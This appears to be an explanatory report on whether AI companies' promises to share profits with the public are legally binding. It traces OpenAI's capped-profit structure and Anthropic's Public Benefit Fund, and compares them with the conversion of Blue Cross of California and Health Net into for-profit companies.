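# Do AI companies' promises to share their profits survive restructuring and conversion?

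## What makes a promise to share profits binding

Several AI companies have promised the public a share of the money if the technology makes them extraordinarily rich. OpenAI (2019) announced that investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and that any profit above this cap would go to a nonprofit. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and that its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their own holdings.

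How binding a promise to share profits is depends on its legal form. Most of the rules come from American charity law and corporate law, and the AI companies draw on both. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a business under it, and Anthropic is a business with a stated public purpose.

### Nonprofits and companies

A business corporation's shareholders own it and stand to receive its profits, and its directors owe duties to the company and to them. A nonprofit corporation has directors but no owners. It may charge for its services, pay salaries and run a surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus to anyone as profit. The California Department of Justice, in its *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, describes a charity's assets as "irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes". Directors can dissolve a charity, but they must transfer its assets to another nonprofit with the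 same or similar purposes. The directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and if a donor gives money for a particular purpose, the charity must spend it only on that.

A nonprofit may still sell what it owns, including a whole hospital or insurance business. Such a sale to a for-profit company is called a conversion, and so is turning the nonprofit itself into a for-profit company. The nonprofit must receive fair value, the price an informed buyer under no pressure would pay, because any shortfall is a gift of charitable property to private owners. If a charity sells a hospital worth $300 million for $200 million, the public loses $100 million, even if the charity spends the entire $200 million on good causes.

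In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's business are incorporated, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose and whose shareholders expect a return. In California, the same term is the usual legal name for a nonprofit charity.

Directors of a PBC may weigh a wider range of interests than directors of an ordinary company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. On Gadinis's account, Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site. The directors of a PBC must instead balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's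 conduct materially affects, and the purpose in the charter. This gives them wide discretion, but it does not entitle any member of the public to a share of the profits. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come if the public benefit becomes costly.

### Votes and money

A share usually gives its holder a vote, mainly on who sits on the board, and an economic interest, meaning a proportionate part of any dividends and of the proceeds if someone buys the company. A company can separate these two rights by issuing different classes of stock, and several of the promises to the public include only one of them.

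Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, contains both kinds of split. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, holds Class T stock, which generally carries the power to elect and remove a majority of the board and has no economic rights. The trustees themselves hold no equity and take no share of the profits, according to Anthropic. A single Class F share, in the hands of a company that the founders control, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, again with no economic rights. Class N works the other way. Its holders, mostly strategic business partners, have the same claim on the money as ordinary shareholders and no votes. (The letters have no fixed meaning. At OpenAI, Class N is the stock through which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors.)

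A body that holds only votes on the public's behalf can influence what a company does but may never receive any money from it. If it holds only an economic interest, it may receive a great deal of money, but it cannot stop the board from making decisions that reduce the amount.

Economic interests also differ in how they pay out. Someone who owns 5 percent of a company's shares gains and loses in proportion with every other shareholder. A residual claim pays its holder nothing until all other claims have been paid, then pays all the remaining profit. OpenAI's cap gave its nonprofit a residual claim, so the value of the promise lay mostly in the chance of enormous profits.

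### The attorney general and the public

If an uncle leaves money in a private trust for his niece and the trustee squanders it, the niece can sue. A charity for the relief of poverty has no particular beneficiary who can sue, so English courts let the Crown's senior lawyer act for the public. In the United States, each state's attorney general has this role. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, gives this history in an excerpt from the institute's draft restatement of charity law.

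The attorney general has authority over charities of every legal form, and can investigate them, obtain documents, issue subpoenas and join court cases that involve charitable assets. An attorney general may not substitute their own judgment for the directors' on matters within the directors' discretion, and the role does not make a charity's assets government property. Formally, an attorney general can only ask a court to act, but in practice attorneys general also influence how charities govern themselves through informal means.

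Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Ordinary members of the public usually lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. In *State of Missouri ex rel. Garry E. Champion*, a Missouri court said that a member of the public has an interest in a charity's work but not in its property, and so cannot sue over misuse of its funds. A charity's own members may also lack standing. In *425 Mass. 270* (1997), the highest court of Massachusetts described an earlier case in which members of the Christian Science Mother Church sued to uphold the church's manual. They lost because they had no private interest at stake, and it was the attorney general's job to represent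 the public's interest.

There are exceptions. Fellow trustees can generally sue, and in many states so can the person who set up a charitable trust. Courts also allow suits by people with a "special interest" in the charity. According to an opinion in CALI's casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, that interest must be specific and personal, and distinct from the concern that all members of the community share. A resident of a charitable home might meet that test. The wider the class of beneficiaries, the harder the test is to meet, and when the beneficiaries are all of humanity, it is difficult to see who could claim an interest that others lack.

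Enforcement therefore rests largely on one official, the attorney general, who has many other duties. *Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, from Church Law & Tax, quotes a court that called such supervision "necessarily sporadic" and for that reason favored letting more people sue. The size of California's register supports the court's description, with some 135,000 charities listed when the state's Department of Justice wrote its guide. Anyone there may file a complaint, and staff review every one, but the attorney general decides whether to go to court.

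### When a purpose can no longer be carried out

When a charity's purpose can no longer be carried out, as with a fund for treating smallpox patients, of whom there have been none for decades, a court can redirect its property to a purpose close to the original one. This doctrine is called cy pres, from a French phrase for "as near as possible".

The Utah Code's *Cy pres* section is typical of the modern rule. If a charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, the trust does not fail, the property does not return to the giver, and the court may direct its use in a way consistent with the giver's charitable purposes. The *Cy pres* section of the Vermont Statutes Online lets a trustee, any interested person or the attorney general ask for this. In a Texas will case reproduced in CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts*, the state's attorney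 general, John Cornyn, intervened to argue that one clause had created a charitable trust, and moved for cy pres.

*Beyond Donor Intent* explains that the older rule is stricter because whoever asks for cy pres must also show that the donor had a general charitable intent, meaning a wish for the gift to continue in some altered form. Without it, the trust fails and the money returns to the donor or, more often, to the donor's estate.

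Courts apply the same idea, with variations, to nonprofit corporations. It matters for conversions because a charity that has sold its only hospital can no longer run one, and someone must decide what purpose the proceeds should serve. But the prospect of making more money from a different use of the assets is not one of the four grounds.

### The forms a promise can take

The promises of AI companies, and those of the insurers and hospitals that converted before them, come in five legal forms.

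A contract term among a company's investors can change whenever the parties agree, and usually only the parties can enforce it. OpenAI negotiated its caps investor by investor, and warned in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites press reports that the cap was to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged.

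A company can also write its promise into its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The board and shareholders ordinarily must both approve any amendment, and shareholders are the ones who can sue if the directors ignore the charter. The people who control the promise are therefore largely those who would gain from dropping it. Shareholders can also vote to give up the company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The promise is more binding if the charter gives an outside party, such as a nonprofit, a veto over amendments.

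When a separate charity owns the shares, the company no longer controls them. The charity's directors can sell or exchange them, but only for fair value, and the attorney general can go to court if they accept less. Much then depends on how independent those directors are. At OpenAI the two boards overlapped so heavily that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, asked for at least two nonprofit directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Anthropic, by contrast, wholly owns the limited liability company that serves as its fund and holds the shares. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this form for flexibility between different kinds of giving. California does hold such a company accountable as a charitable trustee to the extent that it accepts property for charitable purposes, so the form alone does not exempt a fund from an attorney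 general's oversight.

An attorney general or another regulator can attach conditions to approving a transaction, or to not opposing it. These conditions can demand more than the general law does, but normally only regulators can enforce them, so they depend on a regulator still monitoring the company years later. Regulators can also relax them, usually by agreement with the company. Jennings declined to object to OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization, an exchange of one set of ownership claims for another, after the company accepted a list of commitments, including advance notice to the attorney general of significant changes in corporate governance.

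A pledge is a promise to give that no charter, ownership right or settlement supports. Whoever made it can change it at will, and generally nobody can enforce it, though courts sometimes hold donors to a promise that a charity has relied on. The S-1 describes the Anthropic founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", which featured prominently in its 2004 prospectus, was not legally binding either, as Ortutay notes. Once a donor gives the pledged money, the charity that receives it must use it for charitable purposes.

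One announcement can contain promises of different strength. Anthropic has already moved 846.8 million shares into its fund. It may also add 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise in value above a set baseline, but the board decides whether to make each addition.

### Five questions for each case

Legal form may matter less than this classification implies. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, a conventional for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all of them end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. That is a judgment about the companies' conduct in general. Promises to share profits allow a narrower test, since one can follow each promise over time and see what became of it. The conversions of American nonprofit insurers and hospitals are useful here because their outcomes are known. The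 same five questions apply to every case:

1. What did the company, its founders or the nonprofit promise? An amount, a percentage and a general aim are very different commitments.
2. In what legal form did they make the promise? The form can change along the way, as when a contract term gives way to a block of shares.
3. Who could change it, and did those people stand to gain from the change?
4. Who could enforce it, and did they have the means and the will to do so?
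5. What did the public receive? Assets set aside are not yet money spent. At the closing share price on November 23, 2026, the stake in Anthropic's fund was worth about $74 billion, and the company had announced no timetable for distributing any of it.

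## OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit and expected donations to pay for its research. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but only a fraction of the money arrived, according to tax records cited in Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). By 2018 the board had concluded that donations could never cover the cost of computing power. OpenAI told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

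OpenAI needed investors, who expect a share of the profits, so in March 2019 it announced a capped-profit business, OpenAI LP. According to a court filing (OpenAI, 2025), the company formed this partnership in September 2018 and changed it into a limited liability company in January 2023. The profit caps remained in place after that change.

### What the investors signed

At OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, the nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business. The investors and employees were limited partners, who normally have no part in management. Their paperwork opened with a large purple box in which OpenAI warned investors that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, that it might never make one, and that it could put all its cash back into research without owing them anything.

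OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress and the risk to investors fell.

The nonprofit had two claims on the partnership's profits. The first was a capped stake, which it received in return for assets it had transferred to the partnership. According to OpenAI's letter, the stake was set at the fair market value of those assets, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had requested. The second was a claim on everything above the caps. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, so by its own forecast most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

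As a further protection, OpenAI reserved the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several advocates who campaigned against OpenAI's later plans, points out that the nonprofit could therefore have declined to sell AGI. That would have served the mission as the nonprofit understood it, but it would also have removed the most likely source of profits above the caps.

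### The order of payments

OpenAI published the 100-fold cap and the rule on excess profits. It did not publish the later investors' caps or the order in which investors would receive their money, and five years after the announcement Fortune (2024) still called their entitlements "opaque". The best evidence on the order comes from documents that Kahn saw in January 2023, when Microsoft was making its largest investment. Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). On Kahn's account, OpenAI would pay out its profits in this order:

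1. The first investors recover the capital they put in.
2. Microsoft receives 75 percent of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's share falls to 49 percent, which it keeps until it has made $92 billion. The other venture investors and the employees share another 49 percent until they have made about $150 billion.
4. Once the investors reach these caps, their shares pass to the nonprofit.

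AIwire's *Microsoft Seeks $10B Investment in OpenAI* (2023) quotes the news site Semafor, whose unnamed sources gave the same percentages. The 2 percent left over in the third step is about the size of the nonprofit's stake according to *Not For Private Gain*, which relies on press reports from 2023. Neither Kahn nor Semafor said who would receive the other 25 percent while Microsoft was recovering its money.

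Court testimony now supports one of these figures. In May 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire reports that Musk's lawyer took Nadella through a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the company's board to expect a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. Nadella confirmed the figures. The $150 billion limit for everyone else still rests on the documents Kahn saw.

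If OpenAI had paid out all its profits on these terms and no cap had grown, it would have had to distribute about $323 billion before every further dollar went to the nonprofit. By then the nonprofit would already have received $64 billion to $77 billion, mostly by taking over Microsoft's share once Microsoft reached its cap. This figure is a range because the accounts don't make clear whether the $92 billion includes the original $13 billion. The $323 billion was a little under four years of profits for Microsoft, which was earning about $85 billion a year before tax at the time.

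OpenAI was far from that in 2023. Its projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million and its projected net loss was $544.5 million, excluding employee stock options.

### One investor's stake

Khosla Ventures was one of the first-round investors. *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that the firm's founder, Vinod Khosla, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. That is 5 percent of the company. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the maximum return would be $5 billion.

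In the simplest case, Khosla keeps its 5 percent stake and OpenAI pays every owner in proportion. Khosla then receives $5 of every $100 that OpenAI distributes. The first $50 million it receives returns its capital, and its payments stop at $5 billion, when total distributions reach $100 billion. After that, the nonprofit receives Khosla's $5 of every $100, and the remaining $95 still goes to the other owners until they reach their own caps.

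New investors complicate this by diluting existing ones. If later rounds cut Khosla's share to 2.5 percent, the firm would not reach $5 billion until OpenAI had distributed $200 billion. Microsoft's reported priority would delay it further. The cap limited what Khosla could receive, but when the nonprofit began to benefit depended on deals OpenAI had yet to make. OpenAI has also not explained how individual caps such as Khosla's fitted within the group-wide limit of $150 billion.

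### Lower caps that grow

OpenAI lowered the cap on returns for new investors, as it had said it would. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft's cap of $92 billion is about seven times its $13 billion investment.

But the new terms also let the caps grow. Press reports of a 20 percent annual rise go back to a January 2023 story in the technology site The Information, which The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) summarizes. Evidence in Musk's lawsuit supports these reports for Microsoft. GeekWire reports that a footnote in Smith's memo showed a 20 percent annual increase starting in 2025. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) adds that the $92 billion was a "target redemption amount" and that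 the increase came on top of inflation.

No court evidence shows whether the same growth applied to the first-round investors, though press reports described it as a change to the caps in general. If it did, and leaving inflation aside, the effect would have been as follows:

| Years of growth at 20% | First-round cap | Most that Khosla's $50 million could earn | Microsoft's $92 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
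| 0 | 100 times | $5 billion | $92 billion |
| 4 | 207 times | $10 billion | $191 billion |
| 10 | 619 times | $31 billion | $570 billion |
| 20 | 3,834 times | $192 billion | $3.5 trillion |

A cap that grows this way works much like a debt at 20 percent interest. In the first year, Microsoft's limit would have risen by $18.4 billion. To stop the unpaid part from growing, OpenAI would have had to pay Microsoft at least that much within the year, which at a 49 percent share means distributing more than $37 billion in profit. In the documents Kahn saw, OpenAI forecast that its revenue would pass $1 billion in 2024. The longer the company reinvested its earnings, as its contracts allowed, the more it would have had to pay investors before the nonprofit received its residual share.

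### Who could change the terms

OpenAI and an investor could change that investor's cap without anyone else's agreement. The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's side of the decision. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule was apparently stricter by November 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that nobody with a financial interest in the business could sit on the six-seat board and that no investor had a seat.

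These rules kept directors from voting money to themselves, but they did less about OpenAI's need for capital, which gave even a disinterested board a reason to offer generous terms. An investor was unlikely to accept a lower cap without compensation, while a board short of money might well agree to a higher one, so any change to an existing contract was likely to come at the nonprofit's expense. Large investors also had a say in the structure as a whole. Muppidi and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Seeks New Financial Concessions From Microsoft, a Top Shareholder* that OpenAI could not restructure its for-profit unit without Microsoft's approval, and that the two companies were still negotiating after more than seven months.

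The public had no comparable right. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had announced the 2019 structure publicly and reported it to the office. It cited an annual filing dated November 30, 2020, about twenty months after the announcement, when the structure was already in force. There is no sign that OpenAI asked the attorney general's permission.

Charity law offered some protection in principle. The residual claim belonged to a charity, so if the board let an investor's cap rise, the nonprofit should have received fair value for what it gave up. Microsoft's $10 billion may have been fair value. OpenAI's letter mentions an independent valuation for the 2019 transfer, but none for the 2023 terms. An attorney general would have needed to know the terms to challenge a shortfall, and the public learned of them from leaks.

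Not For Private Gain complained in November 2025 that OpenAI had never disclosed the details of the caps, and that without them outsiders could not fully assess what the nonprofit had given up. It is also unclear what counted toward a cap. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI, according to Quartz. The published terms don't show whether any of that money reduced what OpenAI owed Microsoft under the cap.

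### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as directors. The board needed nobody else's consent. Fortune (2023) reviewed a chart showing that the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company that employees and investors owned. It found nothing in the investment materials like a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a particular executive leaves. Nadella testified that the board had not told Microsoft in advance.

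Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later explained the decision in testimony for the Musk trial. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* reports that they said Altman was untrustworthy, had withheld information from the board and had sometimes lied. They do not mention the profit cap in that account.

The reversal took five days. Investors tried to undo the decision, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's employees (Fortune, 2023). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding that the board take Altman back. According to OpenAI's letter, virtually all of its employees supported Altman. By November 22 Altman was chief executive again, and Toner and McCauley were off the board,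 according to *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023).

Microsoft also had some influence on who replaced them. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI later appointed. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for an opinion, and that the board was free to ignore it. Microsoft then held a nonvoting observer seat until July 2024.

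OpenAI says the nonprofit came out of these events stronger. It added five independent directors within months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. OpenAI also rejects the argument, made by a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, that employees backed Altman to protect their own financial stakes.

Whatever the employees' motives, the episode showed a limit of the nonprofit's control. The board clearly had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the business it controlled consisted largely of people who could resign and computers that Microsoft supplied. The nonprofit's residual claim had value only if the staff and funding stayed, so anyone able to withdraw them had leverage over the board. In principle, they could also have used that leverage in a negotiation over the caps, but the evidence for this is indirect because the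 2023 dispute was about the chief executive, not money.

### How much the cap was worth

The cap drew doubts from the start. On the day OpenAI announced it, TechCrunch calculated that an investor with $10 million in the company would have to earn $1 billion before the limit applied, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in a July 2019 email quoted by Gizmodo that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

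Hood was right for any ordinary success. If OpenAI had eventually distributed $150 billion on the terms Kahn reported, the nonprofit would have received less than $3 billion, all of it from its 2 percent stake.

The defense of the cap is that OpenAI designed it for extraordinary success. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that the company would one day distribute $2 trillion. With fixed caps, investors would have taken about $255 billion and the nonprofit about $1.75 trillion, so that chance would have been worth about $87 billion to the nonprofit, before any discount for the wait. If all the caps had first grown at 20 percent a year for ten years, investors would have taken about $1.5 trillion and the nonprofit less than $500 billion, and the same chance would have been worth about $24 billion. The 5 percent figure is invented, but the growth in this scenario would have reduced the nonprofit's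 claim by almost three-quarters at any probability.

By late 2024, the original caps seemed more likely to matter than they had in 2019. In October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, more than 150 times the valuation at which Khosla had invested. Dilution makes it uncertain how close the first-round stakes were to being worth 100 times their cost, and a valuation reflects only expected profits.

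Investors' behavior also suggests, though less clearly, that the profit cap mattered. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that the money it did raise came on condition that the structure change soon. If the cap had been too high to matter, investors would have had little reason to insist on this. OpenAI's own explanation was that the structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and some investors may have objected more to its unfamiliarity than to the cap. Microsoft's position is easier to interpret. Muppidi and Holmes report that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to give up its rights to future profits in exchange for a stake of roughly 33 percent in the reorganized business. Microsoft spent months bargaining over those rights, which suggests it considered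 them valuable.

The public had received little by then. OpenAI was still spending more than it earned, so there were no profits above the caps to pass on. Nadella knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source technology from it. OpenAI considers free access to ChatGPT, which had more than 500 million users by May 2025, the main way it has delivered on its mission. Free access benefits the public, but it does not depend on the cap, and companies that never promised to share their profits also offer free chatbots.

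In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. On May 5, 2025, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. In a letter to employees, Altman argued that a capped-profit structure had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. Everyone, including the nonprofit, would hold ordinary stock instead. The nonprofit would exchange its capped stake and its residual claim for shares, but OpenAI had not yet settled how many.

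## Blue Cross of California and the first large conversion foundations

About thirty years before OpenAI's restructuring, California had to decide what the public should receive when a nonprofit's business became a for-profit company. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and the state approved the move without requiring any payment to the public. Blue Cross then agreed to give $100 million over 20 years. In 1996 it turned over all its assets, worth about $3 billion, to two new foundations.

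The most detailed account comes from Gary Mendoza, the state official who negotiated the final deal. He later described it to North Carolina legislators who were preparing for a possible conversion of their own Blue Cross plan, and his testimony appears in the General Assembly's *Report to the 1998 Session of the 1997 General Assembly* (1998). By then Mendoza was advising the North Carolina plan and presented California's deal as a model, but newspaper reports from the 1990s support most of his dates and figures.

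### A restructuring without a payment

Blue Cross plans grew out of an experiment in Dallas in 1929, when Baylor University's hospital offered teachers 21 days of care for $6 a year. According to Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013), a history by the advocacy group Consumers Union, hospitals and civic groups supplied most of the starting money for the plans that followed. Nearly all the plans charged everyone in a community the same rate, whatever their age or health. They were fully exempt from federal income tax until 1987, and many states gave them charitable status. Consumers Union argued from this history that the public had a claim on a plan's value if the plan became a for-profit company.

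In July 1991 Blue Cross of California asked the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated most health plans there, for permission to restructure. Blue Cross would transfer substantially all of its operating assets to WellPoint and receive all of WellPoint's stock, 80 million shares. The department approved this in January 1993. The next month WellPoint sold 19.5 million new shares to the public for about $510 million. WellPoint kept that money, and Blue Cross, which sold none of its shares, still owned 80.4 percent of the company.

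California law required a nonprofit health plan that converted to give its fair value to charity. The department decided that Blue Cross had not converted, because a nonprofit still held the stock. That reading was partly reasonable, since Blue Cross had exchanged one kind of property for another and still owned most of it. But Blue Cross had served the public by running a nonprofit health plan, and a commercial company now did most of that work. Blue Cross held shares worth more than $2 billion and had no stated plan for using them.

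Legislators were the first to object, and a bill introduced in March 1993 would have retroactively treated the restructuring as a conversion. Blue Cross kept the bill from passing by agreeing that August to pay health programs $5 million a year for 20 years. The Los Angeles Times, in *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity* (1993), quoted Frank Hill, a state senator who helped negotiate the agreement: "What Blue Cross did clearly was legal". He added that it "just wasn't right".

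WellPoint's shares closed at $27.875 on the day of the agreement, which made Blue Cross's stake worth $2.23 billion. The promised payments were worth about $49 million at the time, or roughly 2 percent of the stake, with later payments discounted at 8 percent a year.

### From $100 million to $3 billion

Mendoza had become Commissioner of Corporations the month before. He spent most of the next three years on the case, and the terms changed several times:

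| Date | Step | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| August 1993 | Blue Cross settles with legislators | $5 million a year for 20 years |
| May 6, 1994 | Mendoza writes to Blue Cross's directors | $100 million in 1994, and at least 40 percent of Blue Cross's WellPoint shares |
| May 12, 1994 | Blue Cross makes an offer | 12 million shares worth $363 million and $25 million in 1994, on top of the 1993 promise |
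| May 26, 1994 | Blue Cross files a commitment | $100 million in 1994, and a plan to use all its assets for the public |
| September 1995 | Mendoza approves a plan tied to a merger | About $1 billion in cash and $2.3 billion in shares |
| May 1996 | Blue Cross converts | About $1 billion in cash and $1.9 billion in shares |

The largest change came over two weeks in May 1994, when Blue Cross went from offering 12 million shares to committing all its assets. Mendoza's chronology gives no reason for this. A new policy at the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which owns the brand, may be part of the explanation. The association had barred its members from becoming for-profit companies for most of its history, but it dropped that rule in June 1994. Blue Cross of California could then convert fully and keep its name, which made a complete settlement more attractive to the company.

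Mendoza had unusual power over the outcome. In most states, an insurance regulator oversees an insurer's solvency and the attorney general oversees charitable property, and the two may have different goals. California law gave the Commissioner of Corporations both jobs for nonprofit health plans. Blue Cross therefore needed approval from the same official who could demand that it account for its charitable assets.

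Advocates and legislators kept the case from closing early. Consumers Union and a coalition of 170 community organizations demanded the full market value and an independent board, and the department held public hearings across the state in December 1994. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, Blue Cross also insulted a legislative leader by claiming he didn't understand the market, and annoyed Governor Pete Wilson by hesitating to join an insurance pool Wilson was promoting. The article attributes much of the final sum to these mistakes, but adds that the law was on Mendoza's side.

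The published share price helped all of them, because anyone could multiply it by Blue Cross's 80 million shares and compare the result with the latest offer. The Los Angeles Times did this in *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994), which put the stake at $2.4 billion. In the letter to Blue Cross's directors, Mendoza wrote that no shareholder would accept such a low return on an investment, an argument that would have been harder to make if the value of the business had been in dispute.

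WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, disagreed, telling Governing magazine that the charities had benefited from the company's "good performance". He had a point, because WellPoint's managers had built a business that investors wanted to own. But the managers built it from charitable assets, and investors paid for the 20 percent they bought.

### What a market price leaves out

A buyer who wants control of a whole company will often pay more than the share price, which shows what investors will pay for a small part of it. In October 1994 Consumers Union released a leaked letter in which Mendoza reported investment bankers' advice that a buyer might want all of Blue Cross's assets. The department also treated the 1993 transfer to WellPoint as a deal between related parties, and urged both companies to look for a merger partner or buyer.

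Blue Shield of California, a rival insurer, offered $4.8 billion for WellPoint. Blue Cross's directors rejected the offer and chose a merger with Health Systems International, the parent of another large health plan, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Health Giants' Deal Off*. At Blue Shield's price, 80.4 percent would have been about $3.9 billion, at least half a billion more than the plan Mendoza approved that September. The comparison is rough because a bid's worth depends on how and when the buyer pays, but it suggests that the market price was closer to a minimum than to the most the public could have received.

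The merger collapsed in December 1995, after the two chief executives quarreled over management roles and pay. The charities' funding had depended on the deal, and Los Angeles clinics had been counting on the money. Mendoza said Blue Cross's obligation remained "unmet" and asked for a new proposal. He approved one in March 1996, on his last day in office.

The final plan avoided most of the valuation problem by giving the foundation all of Blue Cross's shares. Mendoza argued that a foundation that receives 100 percent of a company's stock captures 100 percent of its value by definition, so nobody has to estimate that value. This is largely right, but the foundation can still lose money if the company issues new shares too cheaply or if the share price falls before the foundation sells. The parties also still had to negotiate a price for the one part of the business that Blue Cross had kept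 outside WellPoint.

### Health Net's negotiated price

Health Net, then California's second-largest health maintenance organization, had converted in 1992 without a listed share price. Its managers first proposed to value it at $108 million, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. The 32 managers involved would buy the company for $1.5 million, and Health Net itself would pay the rest to charity over 15 years.

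Consumers Union called this far too low, and outside companies offered up to $300 million. In *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan*, the Los Angeles Times reported that Blue Cross of California, one of the bidders, and others complained of a conflict of interest because the managers dominated the board judging rival offers. Health Net rejected all the outside offers. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Mendoza's predecessor, Thomas Sayles, reached a settlement in February 1992 under which Health Net would pay $75 million at once and $225 million plus interest later to a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation.

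That was almost three times the managers' first figure, and it still looks low in hindsight. According to an essay published by Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, the size of the transaction was about $350 million initially and more than $1 billion after later mergers. The foundation shared in the rise because it had also acquired nonvoting stock, and by 1995 it was the largest shareholder in Health Net's parent company. Some of the increase came from businesses that joined the group after 1992, so the gap is not an exact measure of Sayles's error. But an official who must set a price without a market can protect the charity by including shares in the deal, since they gain value if the price was too low.

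### Cash, shares and control

An insurer can't simply give its wealth to a charity, because it needs its reserves to pay claims. Martin Eakes, who helped lead a coalition of North Carolina nonprofits, told the state's legislators that the company instead keeps its cash, buildings and customers, and the foundation receives the stock. If a nonprofit worth $2 billion sold $2 billion of new shares and gave nothing to charity, the buyers would own a company worth $4 billion, because the company would still have the money they paid.

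California combined the two methods. In May 1996 the deal worked as follows:

1. WellPoint paid all its shareholders $10 a share, which gave Blue Cross $800 million.
2. Blue Cross became a for-profit corporation, with a new charity, the California HealthCare Foundation, as its only shareholder.
3. WellPoint merged into that corporation, which took the WellPoint name. Shareholders received two new shares for every three old ones, so the foundation ended up with 53.4 million shares, still 80.4 percent of the total.
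4. The company paid $235 million for what Blue Cross had kept outside WellPoint, including its name and about 310,000 members.

A second charity, The California Endowment, received $900 million of the cash. The HealthCare Foundation kept $135 million and the shares, but had to pass 80 percent of the proceeds from any share sales to the Endowment. Published totals for the deal range from about $2.9 billion to $3.3 billion, probably because the value of the shares changed.

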